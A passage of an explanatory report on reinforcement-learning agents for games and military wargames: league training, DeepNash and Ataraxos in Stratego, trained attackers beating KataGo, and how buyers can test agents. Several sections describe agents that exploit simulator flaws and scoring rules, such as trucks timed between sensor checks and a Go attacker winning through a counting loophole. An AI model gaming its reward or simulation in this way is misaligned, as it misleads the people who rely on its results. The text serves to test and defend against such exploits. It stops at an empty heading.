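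A league smaller than AlphaStar's may not work as well. *TStarBot-X* (2020) had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, while AlphaStar had three main agents and nine exploiters. Training steadily improved the agent, but the strategies in the league were much less varied and strong than the developers wanted. League training can fix only the weaknesses that the exploiters find. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that pursue set goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses. Officers commissioning a Red agent could choose such goals themselves, for example by asking for one Blue exploiter that attacks only supply lines and another that attacks only at night.

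### Smaller steps instead of more opponents

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether self-play needs all this extra machinery. Their starting point was a method called magnetic mirror descent, which chooses each new policy π to maximise

E[q(a)] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1 ÷ η) × KL(π, π_old)

The first term is the expected value of the agent's actions. KL measures how different two policies are, so the second term pulls the agent towards a fixed reference policy, ρ, such as one that chooses actions at random. The last term discourages it from moving far from its current policy. A larger α strengthens the pull towards ρ, and a larger η allows bigger changes in each update.

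The two settings have to match. In rock-paper-scissors, with equal thirds as the reference, it is possible to calculate what one update does to a policy that is already close to equal thirds:

| Step size η | Pull α | Effect of one update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | about 4% further from equal thirds |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 1% closer |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 5% further away |

Without the pull, the agent spirals outwards. With it, the agent spirals inwards, as long as the steps are small enough.

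PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement-learning methods, has similar parts, although researchers had often dismissed it for games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues compared PPO and two related methods with game-theoretic ones, including one based on fictitious play and one on double oracle. They used five games with simple rules, such as tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. The games have between 236 million and 29 billion possible states, because a state includes the whole history of play, but the team wrote software that can still calculate exploitability exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, the game-theoretic methods never did better than PPO and the two related methods, and usually did much worse. PPO and the related methods needed a stronger push towards random play than is usual in single-player problems, which may be why earlier tests had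 found them weak.

The team had predicted this result, and it tested only one version of each game-theoretic method, for 10 million steps. Still, a military project has good reason to try ordinary self-play with carefully chosen settings before training a league.

### Why hidden information changes the problem

When forces are hidden, the value of a move depends not only on the position it leads to, as in chess, but also on what the player would have done in other situations. Suppose Red attacks at the ford in 30% of games and always sends a column of trucks there when it does. In some of the other games, it sends an empty column as a decoy, which looks the same to Blue's drone. If Red sends the decoy in 10% of the games without an attack, a column at the ford means a real attack 81% of the time. If it sends the decoy in 80% of them, the figure falls to 35%.

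Red's best decoy rate depends in turn on how Blue responds. Bluffing more often makes opponents expect it, so each bluff gains less, as a researcher explains in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). Simultaneous orders create a similar problem, since neither side knows what the other is about to do.

Poker programs dealt with this by keeping track of every hand an opponent might hold, which they could do because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Stratego player's 40 pieces can have more than 10³³ arrangements. A program cannot list them all, and listing the possible positions of a battalion hidden in a city would be no easier.

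### DeepNash's moving reference

DeepNash avoided the problem by neither estimating the hidden pieces nor looking ahead. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, relied on self-play with a pull towards a reference policy. A constant pull stops the cycling but leaves the agent short of the true equilibrium, so their method moves the reference in three repeated steps:

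1. Change the reward, so that a player loses a little for choosing a move more often than the reference does and gains a little when the opponent does so.
2. Train until the policies settle, which the changed reward guarantees in theory.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference, and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. The first reference strategy chose heads 99.9% of the time, and training settled at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Applying the same formula again gives 47% and 39% heads in the second round, then 48% and 50% in the third.

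A neural network gives every legal move at least a tiny probability, even terrible ones. A player that blunders once in a thousand moves will blunder in about four out of ten 500-move games. DeepNash's developers therefore trained it further to drop very unlikely moves, and filtered out obvious mistakes during play.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and ranked third there. Sokota and colleagues give this result less weight, saying that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including one to Pim Niemeijer, who later played Ataraxos.

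### How Ataraxos learns and plays

Ataraxos, which was far cheaper to train than DeepNash, returned to search, but only after training.

#### Learning to set up and move

One network sets up the 40 pieces, and another moves them. They train together because the set-ups determine which positions the second network practises, and its play determines whether those set-ups win. The current networks play both sides of every training game, sampling moves according to the probabilities they assign. The team tried adding search to these games, but it slowed them down too much to be worthwhile.

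#### Shrinking the updates

Early in training, when the agent is weak, the updates are large and the pull towards random play is strong. Both shrink as the agent improves, because large updates would eventually stop progress and a strong pull would keep a good player making random moves.

According to Sokota and colleagues, the agent doesn't develop its full strength if the pull fades too slowly. If it fades too quickly, the agent improves fast at first, then becomes so predictable that it has little left to learn and is often easy to exploit.

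#### Estimating the hidden pieces

Once the playing networks are finished, a separate belief network is trained on games between copies of the final agent. It learns to predict the true rank of each hidden enemy piece from what one player can see. During play, it generates many complete boards that fit the evidence. Human players reach positions that never come up in self-play, so the team randomly switched off parts of this network during training to make it rely less on familiar patterns.

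#### Searching before each move

For each move it is considering, Ataraxos plays out the game on the sampled boards, with its own move network playing both sides. It stops each playout after 40 moves and uses the network's estimate of who will win. It averages these estimates to value the move. The program then updates its policy once more, using the formula from magnetic mirror descent, and draws its move from the updated policy. Each move took about 1.26 seconds on one graphics chip.

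Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2,095 to 2,218. That gain would mean winning about two games in three against a previously equal opponent, though the team warns that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego. When the researchers removed the term that keeps the new policy close to the move network, the rating dropped to 1,733, far below the level without search. The search had learned to exploit the network's quirks, which other opponents did not share. A planning tool that looks ahead by simulating Red with its own model could fail in the same way.

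### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch national titles. In July 2025, he and Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and prepare. The team paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos's strategy was fixed, so if he found a weakness in one game, he could use it in the next. Ataraxos could not learn from him. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap. Ataraxos could still surprise Niemeijer, because it drew a new set-up for every game and chose its moves by probability. At that year's world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

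Niemeijer had more time to learn the agent's habits in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego. He first played 50 games against the networks without search, winning 21 and losing 26. He then played 50 against the version with search, which used the same set-ups, winning 14 and losing 31.

These results suggest that Ataraxos is hard to exploit, but a few dozen games against one champion leave many possible counterstrategies untried. Measuring its exploitability would require finding the best possible counterstrategy, which Perolat and colleagues call computationally intractable in Stratego.

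Ataraxos developed several habits that nobody had programmed. Players noticed that its moves revealed little about the ranks of its pieces. It used some bluffs less often than people do, and others that people consider far too risky. It also kept its scouts, which can reveal enemy pieces from a distance, until late in the game.

### From Stratego to a combat simulation

Hidden forces, bluffing and long games are all common in war. The games against Niemeijer lasted between 165 and 1,420 moves, so Ataraxos can evidently plan a battle with hundreds of decisions. Stratego only partly matches the hidden forces of war, because players always see where the enemy's pieces are and only have to work out their ranks. In a combat simulation, a belief network would also have to estimate how many units the enemy has and where they are. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) dealt with a closer problem in Obscuro,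 the first program to play better than any human at Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see most of the enemy's pieces.

A simulator can reproduce Stratego's fixed rules exactly, but a combat simulation relies on guesses about weapons, terrain and morale. An equilibrium strategy is safe only to the extent that those guesses are right. If the simulation overstates a missile's performance, self-play will find the best way to use the missile as simulated and the best defence against it.

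Search also needs a fast simulator that can restart from any position. One thousand playouts of 40 moves take 40,000 steps. At the 85 steps a second that Chance and colleagues got from Command, a single decision would take nearly eight minutes. That is too slow for officers in the middle of a game, though a planning staff could wait that long for a few decisions. Ataraxos kept about 60% of its gain from search with 200 playouts of ten moves, which would take about 24 seconds at the same speed.

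A Stratego player moves one piece per turn, so Ataraxos can evaluate the possible moves one by one. In combat, all the units on both sides act at once. Even twelve infantry units have far too many combinations of orders to evaluate one by one. A simulation in which both sides move at once would need either to take orders for one unit at a time, as Atlatl does, or to have an upper level that chooses among a few plans.

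Stratego also has a clear winner, whereas in a war both sides can lose, and both may prefer a ceasefire to a fight to the finish. Blue can still find a policy that guarantees a minimum result by assuming that Red wants only to harm it. But that policy may reject a ceasefire that would leave both sides better off, and a staff that trained its agent this way might conclude that no such deal exists.

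Adding allies raises the problem of the bridge and the ford again. Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to Hanabi, a co-operative card game, where it achieved a perfect score in 90% of three-player games. All the players used networks from the same training, whereas an agent commanding a flank beside human officers would have partners who had trained separately.

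## Testing a trained agent before anyone relies on it

An agent's training score measures how well it performs in the scenarios and against the opponents it trained on, in one simulation. Officers who use the agent will soon change the scenario and the opponent, and a real war would differ from the simulation. Testers can change these conditions one at a time, starting with the scenario, which is the easiest to change.

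### New scenarios

An agent trained on a few starting positions may memorise them, which is much easier than learning to fight in general. In Black and Darken's Atlatl trials, agents that saw the full map beat the scripted agent when every game began from the same position, but scored below it on every board size when each game had a new scenario. A supplier who reports only results from a fixed starting position has given very little evidence that the agent can handle new scenarios.

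To check whether an agent has memorised its training scenarios, testers can set some scenarios aside before training, test the agent on them afterwards, and compare its scores with those of a script playing the same scenarios. Suppose the agent scores 300 in the training scenarios and the script scores 50. If the agent scores 120 in the new scenarios and the script scores −80, the new scenarios were harder for both, and the agent's lead has shrunk only from 250 points to 200. If the agent scores 60 and the script still scores 50, the lead has shrunk to 10 points, and the agent had probably memorised its training scenarios.

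Scenarios can differ from the training set in small or large ways, and the size of the change that breaks the agent is a clue to the cause:

| What the tester changes | What a collapse suggests |
|---|---|
| The whole formation moves a few hexagons | The network depends on map coordinates |
| The enemy starts somewhere else | The agent memorised an opening |
| One side gains or loses units | The agent learned one balance of forces |
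| The battle lasts longer | The agent relied on the game ending when it did |
| The terrain is new | The tactics suit only the training map |

An agent can do well on average over thousands of random scenarios and still fail badly in a few. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for such failures without training an attacker and works with any type of agent. MADRID uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of results instead of only the most extreme one. In a wargame, such a search could repeatedly alter a scenario, by moving a unit or a town, and keep the agent's worst result for each combination of force ratio and terrain. It should compare the agent's result with another player's in the same scenario, because otherwise it will collect battles that nobody could win.

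### An opponent trained to beat the agent

Even a large set of scenarios does not include an enemy who studies the agent. To add one, testers freeze the agent and train a second one solely to beat it. The second agent's win rate gives a lower limit on exploitability (how much the best possible opponent could gain), since a stronger opponent might win more often.

#### The attack on KataGo

The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than the best human players when it has time to search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against it in this way:

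1. The attacker started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would just have taught it to play good Go.
2. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position, but the attacker had no access to the numbers inside it.
3. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won. The team then let KataGo search more and more positions before each move.

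Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest version of KataGo at the time, which examined 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacking program played Go poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring. An officer relying on a wargame agent's estimate of its own success could get similarly little warning of a defeat.

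Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games, then used it without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, Pelrine beat a top KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games, and beat Leela Zero, another strong program, in six of nine. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

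By then KataGo had been public for about three years, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A military agent will have far fewer users, so years of service without an unexpected defeat would be weak evidence that it is sound.

#### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): KataGo's practice positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network called a vision transformer. The table gives some of the attackers' results.

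| Version of KataGo, or its substitute | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, practice positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more practice | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more practice | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more practice | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
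| After nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, KataGo's developer suggests that the network had seen similar shapes many times in games where the rule made no difference. Combat simulations also have rules that seldom matter, such as a limit on how many aircraft one airfield can turn round in an hour, and an agent can easily learn to ignore them.

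The defences made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took little computing. A new attacker won 81% of games against the version with nine rounds of practice when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. However, training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended agent. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

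The developer attributes the persistent weakness to the enormous variety of rings, which differ in size, connections and contents. Self-play explores ordinary fights fairly well but seldom produces rings, so learning to handle one kind helps little with the others. Human players find most of these variations easy.

Volunteers were still training KataGo in 2026. Its training site lists strong new networks from March and April of that year, but it rates networks by their games against other KataGo networks, which would not reveal a weakness they all share. KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions continuing work on particular blind spots through 2025. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, KataGo now also has transformer networks that play more strongly. None of these pages reports a test against a newly trained attacker, so the published finding is still that of Tseng and colleagues,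 whose attackers beat every defence the team tested.

#### What this means for a combat agent

A Go program should be easy to defend against a trained attacker, because the rules are fixed, nothing is hidden and the program plays far better than people. A combat agent usually has none of these advantages. Del Rio and colleagues argue that superhuman results in games transfer only partly to practical wargaming, where projects rarely have enough money, enough data or suitable software. A sponsor should expect a trained attacker to beat a typical military agent, and should ask how much effort that takes.

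The Go results may not apply to other agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though another team won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, a different self-play program, while the replica was examining 800 positions per move. Both Go papers suggest that training methods like DeepNash's, which aim for an equilibrium, might produce agents that are harder to exploit, but neither tested this.

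Testing an agent by training an attacker against it need not be expensive. An attack on Ataraxos that used 14% of Ataraxos's training budget would cost about $1,100. A slow simulator makes the attack more expensive, but it also makes training the agent more expensive. Testers should report the attacker's win rate at several budgets, since an agent that loses to an attacker trained for one day is much easier to exploit than one that withstands an attacker trained for a month.

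### Errors in the simulator

Training rewards whatever raises the score, including tactics that work only because of a flaw in the simulation. Suppose a simulation checks for sensor detections every 60 simulated seconds and always detects a truck that is in the open during a check. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres of open ground in 27 seconds. It has a 45% chance of being detected if it sets out at a random moment, but it always gets across unseen if it sets out just after a check.

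Human players are unlikely to notice this. But if the agent can observe the clock, a few early crossings will succeed because they happen to be well timed, and training will make those departure times more common. After enough games, every Red truck moves just after the check. An analyst who sees only the results might report that Red has discovered a gap in Blue's surveillance.

#### A documented case

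Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had trained an attacker that won by exploiting the scoring rules. Human Go players agree at the end of a game which stones are as good as captured and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules KataGo used, those stones stay on the board, and an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. The attacker fenced off one corner for itself and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and it won because KataGo's larger area did not count.

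This attacker used 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo had trained under the same rules, so the losses were partly its own blunder, but they came from a difference between the program's count of the score and the count people would make. When the team barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The team then repeated the method against the repaired version and found the ring attack, so testing was not finished when the first flaw was fixed.

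Wargame agents have shown milder versions of the same thing. For example, Chance and colleagues' aircraft waited at the edge of missile range in a simulation that did not model fuel.

#### Changing the numbers

Testers can change settings that have no military meaning and see whether the result changes. For example, the simulation could look for trucks every 20 seconds instead of every 60. This would not represent any change in a real battle, but every truck that used to cross unseen between checks would now be spotted. Testers can also rotate the map or change the order in which the program processes units. If the result changes a lot, the agent depends on details of the program.

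Weapon and sensor values do have military meaning, so here a tester looks at how quickly the result changes. Suppose a plan needs two hits from four missiles to destroy a radar:

| Chance that each missile hits | Chance of destroying the radar |
|---|---|
| 80% | 97% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 40% | 52% |

This plan depends heavily on how well the missile performs. That isn't a flaw in the agent, but a commander needs to know it, especially if the 80% figure comes from the manufacturer. Testers should run the frozen agent with the altered values to see how badly the plan fails if the estimate is wrong. If they have the resources, they should then train a new agent with those values to see whether a different plan would have been better.

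#### A second simulation

An agent that exploits one program's flaws should do worse in a program with different ones. Atlatl uses no dice, so an infantry unit in a town always has exactly 50 points left after two full-strength infantry attacks, just enough to stay on the map. In a simulation where damage varied evenly around the same average, the unit would survive only about half the time, and an agent that had learned to leave units at exactly 50 would soon do badly.

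Agreement between two simulations is reassuring only if they are really different. Mukherji and colleagues' three were not, because they built the same simple game in each program. Two military simulations may take their weapon data from the same source, so a wrong missile range would appear in both. Connecting an agent to a second simulation takes work, because that simulation must supply the same observations and accept the same actions. It takes less work to have officers enter the agent's plan by hand and fight the battle in the second simulation.

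#### What validation covers

Validation means checking a model against the real thing for a stated purpose, for example by comparing a modelled radar with trials on a test range, or modelled road speeds with those of an actual brigade. Approval for use with human players does not automatically extend to training agents. People play a few dozen games and mostly do sensible things, while an agent plays millions and is rewarded for exploiting any quirk of the model that raises its score. Analysts therefore need to check the parts of the model that the agent uses most, which the original validation may not have examined.

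#### Having officers watch the replays

Officers can spot behaviour that statistics would miss, such as trucks that always leave exactly on the minute. They should mark every move they can't explain, and the developers should work out whether each one comes from a real tactic, the reward or a flaw in the model. Including some games between people, without telling the officers which ones, would show how often they object to ordinary human play.

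This review can miss flaws that rarely appear in normal play. There was almost nothing to see in KataGo's normal games because rings hardly ever came up. Officers should therefore also watch the games that the agent lost to a trained attacker. Officers may also reject a sound move because it is unfamiliar. Unfamiliar moves are one of the main reasons for building the agent, so developers should test a disputed move before removing it.

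### From the simulator to the real thing

Learned agents have moved from simulation to a real fighter aircraft. In August 2020, the winning agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator (DARPA, 2023). Agents later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. They included what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first in-air tests of such software against a human-piloted F-16 at close range.

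The team started with defensive manoeuvres before allowing attacks. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in the nose-to-nose passes. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the 21 flights.

An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly the agents to measure the difference between simulator and live flight. The aircraft has a safety trip system, and the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. Wargame developers have no similarly quick way to correct their agents against real-world results.

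The flights are good evidence that agents trained in simulation can safely control one aircraft in a real close-range fight, with people supervising. They are weaker evidence about how well the agents fight, since Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, told Breaking Defense that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the tests. There was no route yet to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team chose dogfighting only as a way to start testing such systems in the air.

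Engineers can measure how far an F-16 simulator was off because the aircraft obeys the same aerodynamics on every flight. Nobody can do this for a campaign, which happens once and depends on what an enemy government decides, whether a port stays open and how long exhausted units go on fighting. Suppose a simulation gives an agent's plan a 70% chance of success and the true figure is 55%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level, an army would have to fight the same campaign nearly 80 times.

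Analysts can test parts of a combat model. Exercises can show whether a brigade moves as fast as the model predicts. Analysts can also run a past battle through the simulation, but each battle supplies only one outcome, and anyone who knows it can adjust the model until it matches. Even if every part passes such tests, the model may still combine the parts wrongly.

### What a buyer should ask to see

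| Evidence to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Scores on scenarios set aside before training, beside a script's scores on the same ones | Scores only on the training scenarios |
| Results from several training runs with identical settings | Only the best run |
| The worst scenarios found, and how the testers searched for them | Only an average |
| Win rates for attackers trained against the frozen agent, at several budgets | Wins only against the supplier's own agents |
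| A trial in which officers study the attacker's games and try to copy it | A few games against officers who had no time to prepare |
| Results after changes to time steps, processing order, weapons and sensors | A sudden collapse after a change with no military meaning |
| Results in a second simulation, with a list of the data it shares with the first | Two programs using the same weapon tables |
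| The moves that officers could not explain, with a cause for each | No officer has watched the replays |
| The real trials behind the parts of the model that the agent uses most | "Validated", with no stated purpose |
| All these results for the version on delivery | Results for an earlier version |

Further training can bring back an old weakness or create a new one, so the supplier has to repeat the tests after every update.

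A buyer also needs a contract that lets an independent tester run the military agent's network on any simulated situation, as often as the tester likes, and provides enough licensed copies of the simulation to train an attacker. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker with the same freedom to run KataGo's network, but without access to its weights. A supplier can grant both rights without handing over the network.

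## Using a trained agent as the opponent in a wargame

A trained agent can pass every test of strength and still fight unlike any enemy its players will meet. A sponsor who asks for a better Red may want the strongest possible opponent, or one that plays like a particular adversary, such as a navy that is reluctant to risk its large ships. Reinforcement learning produces the first kind by default. Imitating a particular adversary takes extra work, and information about that adversary that the simulation does not contain.

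### Strength and realism

Training raises an agent's expected score without regard to how a real commander would decide. Ataraxos, a Stratego agent that Sokota and colleagues describe as vastly superhuman, learned bluffs that people consider far too risky. This difference from human play matters a good deal to someone rehearsing against a known enemy, but hardly matters to someone who wants to test a defence.

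The choice can reverse the lesson of a game. Suppose Blue is choosing between two plans, with these invented chances of success:

| Blue's plan | Against the strongest Red | Against a Red that keeps to its doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by day with air support | 40% | 75% |
| Infiltrate by night | 45% | 55% |

A staff that wargames only against the strongest Red will choose to infiltrate by night, while one that wargames only against the doctrinal Red will choose to attack by day. If the staff thinks Red will follow its doctrine with probability *p*, the probability of success is 0.40 + 0.35*p* for the day attack and 0.45 + 0.10*p* for the night infiltration. The day attack is more likely to succeed when *p* is above 20%. The staff has to estimate *p* from intelligence about the enemy, because the simulation can't supply it.

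*Are You REDy?*, an article about the German military research project GhostPlay, argues for a strong Red because traditional methods lack an adaptive one and Blue's designers build their own biases into the enemy, so that surprise comes from "blue negligence in shaping red forces". A learned Red can escape some of those biases because nobody writes its moves, but not all of them, since Blue's side still chooses the reward and builds the simulation.

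GhostPlay's naval successor, GhostPlay@SEA, shows how much such choices can matter. The company 21strategies presented the results in Berlin on 5 November 2026 with Helmut Schmidt University and several arms firms, according to hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026). Monroy (2026), in *First test*, reports that a purely defensive posture often failed in the simulations. That may well be true of a sea battle already under way, but a simulation that begins with the shooting cannot measure whether restraint might have prevented it. The finding is therefore of little use in deciding how a navy should behave in a crisis.

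### Making Red resemble a particular adversary

The most direct method is to change Red's reward function. Suppose an attack by fast boats has a 60% chance of sinking a Blue frigate worth 100 points, and Red loses two boats on average. If each boat is worth 20 points, the attack gains Red 20 points and a trained Red will launch it. If each is worth 40, the attack loses 20 points and Red will not launch it. The decision changes at 30 points per boat. One number therefore represents a navy's reluctance to lose ships, and intelligence analysts can seldom measure it. Even with the right number, the agent may pursue the enemy's aims more skillfully than the enemy's officers would.

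Developers can also restrict Red's moves. Suppose the trained policy gives a 50% probability to attacking at once, 30% to waiting and 20% to withdrawing, but the enemy's doctrine forbids an attack before its artillery is in range. The program sets the probability of attacking to zero and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. It should do this throughout training as well as in the final game, because a network that has always attacked at once has had little practice at waiting. Developers can also imitate a slow chain of command by letting Red issue orders only every few hours. But people write all these limits, so an agent with enough of them is effectively a script again and will never show the staff an enemy who departs from doctrine.

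Recorded games offer a middle course. Developers first train a network to copy the recorded players, then use it as the reference policy ρ in the formula from magnetic mirror descent, where ρ was random play. For a single decision, the policy that best balances a high score against staying close to the records is

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) × exp(q(a) ÷ α)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", q(a) is the expected score of action *a*, and α sets the strength of the pull towards the records. Suppose recorded commanders attacked at the bridge nine times in ten and at the ford once, though the ford is worth 60 points and the bridge 50:

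| Pull α | How often Red attacks at the ford |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 2 | 94% |

A sponsor could ask for several versions of Red along this scale, from one that repeats the habits in the records to one that exploits every opening. Suitable records are hard to find because American or allied officers play Red in most games that have a Red side, so a network that copies them learns how those officers imagine the enemy.

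The commander profiles Niewood suggested could take two forms. A developer can express a profile as numbers, for example for caution and speed of decision, and feed them to the network as extra inputs. If the numbers and the matching rewards vary from game to game, one agent learns to play many kinds of commander. A profile can also be a written description for a language model. Either way, someone has to fill in the profile. Losey reports that when Niewood spoke, the retired general David Deptula pointed out that China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe. Niewood said the Air Force was working with the intelligence agencies to understand, among other things, how adversaries might use AI in war. If an enemy staff plans with its own trained agents, a realistic Red will play more like the strongest Red.

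Developers can check whether a Red agent is realistic by withholding some recorded decisions from training and counting how often the agent makes the same ones. They can also mix the agent's games with games in which specialists on the enemy country play Red, and ask other specialists to tell them apart. If the specialists cannot, the agent matches what they believe about the enemy, but in peacetime such a test cannot show whether the enemy would actually fight that way.

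### The Army engineers' naval agents

In fiscal year 2021, researchers at the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center used deep reinforcement learning to build Red agents for a maritime wargame that compares courses of action, and described the agents' behaviour as credible. *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training* (Rinuado, Leonard and Morey, 2024) reports the work that followed, which compared three learning methods. Deep Q-Networks, which estimate the value of every available action and normally take the one with the highest value, produced the best agents. PPO, which did well in Rudolph and colleagues' games of hidden information, did worse here, as did the related method Advantage Actor Critic.

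A Red agent that always takes the highest-value action will do the same thing every time it meets the same situation, so an officer who finds a trick can repeat it. PPO produces action probabilities, which let an agent vary its play. The comparison did not measure whether people could predict the agents.

The agents performed acceptably in scenarios that differed from the one they trained on. The team also trained a Blue agent against a Red agent that had already finished learning. This showed that the team's software could run one agent against another, but it was only the first of the many such rounds in league training.

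The evidence for the agents' credibility comes from the researchers' observations of play, which suggested two principles of war: economy of force, which means using as little force as possible on secondary tasks, and mass, which means concentrating strength at the decisive point. This is an encouraging sign that the agents had learned to fight sensibly, but it is weak evidence of realism, because almost any simulation that rewards damage will teach an agent to concentrate. In Atlatl, two infantry units arriving together beat one by simple arithmetic. If a real navy disperses its ships out of caution, an agent that did the same would represent it more realistically, even though it would follow the principle of mass less closely.

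An agent's tactics also depend on how its opponent was armed in training. The Naval Review criticised a similar experiment in which learned agents controlled Red fast attack craft and a Blue frigate escorting a tanker. The Red boats co-ordinated well and did not all chase the same target, and both sides' tactics improved from run to run. But the frigate seemed to have no long-range anti-ship missiles or defensive missiles, only some short-range weapons and a gun that appeared ineffective. Red had therefore learned to attack a ship that few navies would send on such a mission, and its boats might not survive the approach to a better-armed one.

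### The Mindgame tournament

The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament, a public trial of a strong Red against serving officers, was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results were public by 5 December 2026. Players face an AI-controlled adversary online, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. They use Command Professional Edition, the version of Command: Modern Operations that Chance and colleagues needed for training. Harper reports that anyone in the US armed forces, active or reserve, could apply, as could government civilians and defence contractors.

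The Marine Corps announcement says the opponent is "not a scripted computer opponent". It credits Strategy Robot, the company that built the opponent, with "computational game-theory techniques" that generate, evaluate and adapt courses of action as the game unfolds. The announcement does not mention reinforcement learning.

#### What Strategy Robot has built before

Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Strategy Robot in 2018, a year after his program Libratus beat four leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker. The company holds an exclusive licence to Libratus's technology, according to the university. *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* (Simonite, 2019) reported that it had won a US Army contract worth up to $10 million. Its products now include a game-solving platform, software that exploits opponents' weaknesses and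 a tool that generates courses of action, according to Craft's company profile, *Strategy Robot*.

Sandholm described Libratus's three parts in a Fortune (2017) interview. One computed a strategy before play began, another refined it during the game, and the third kept improving the program's own strategy in the background. The first part used counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and, at each decision, adds up how much better each alternative move would have done. This total is the move's "regret". It then chooses moves in proportion to their positive regrets. If holding fire has a total regret of 30 and firing at once has 10, it holds fire three times in four. In a two-sided zero-sum game, the average of all its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

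This resembles self-play, but Libratus stored its regrets in tables and did not train a neural network on rewards. Command has far too many situations for such tables, so Strategy Robot has presumably replaced them, though whether the replacement uses reinforcement learning is not public. A very long training run inside Command seems unlikely, given how slowly Command ran for Chance and colleagues. An agent that compares a few candidate plans during play would need far fewer steps, which fits the announcement's wording. Marine Corps University says people play one turn every day or two in its other online tournament, the Commandant's Cup. A similar pace in Mindgame would leave the agent hours to search.

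#### What "adapts" could mean

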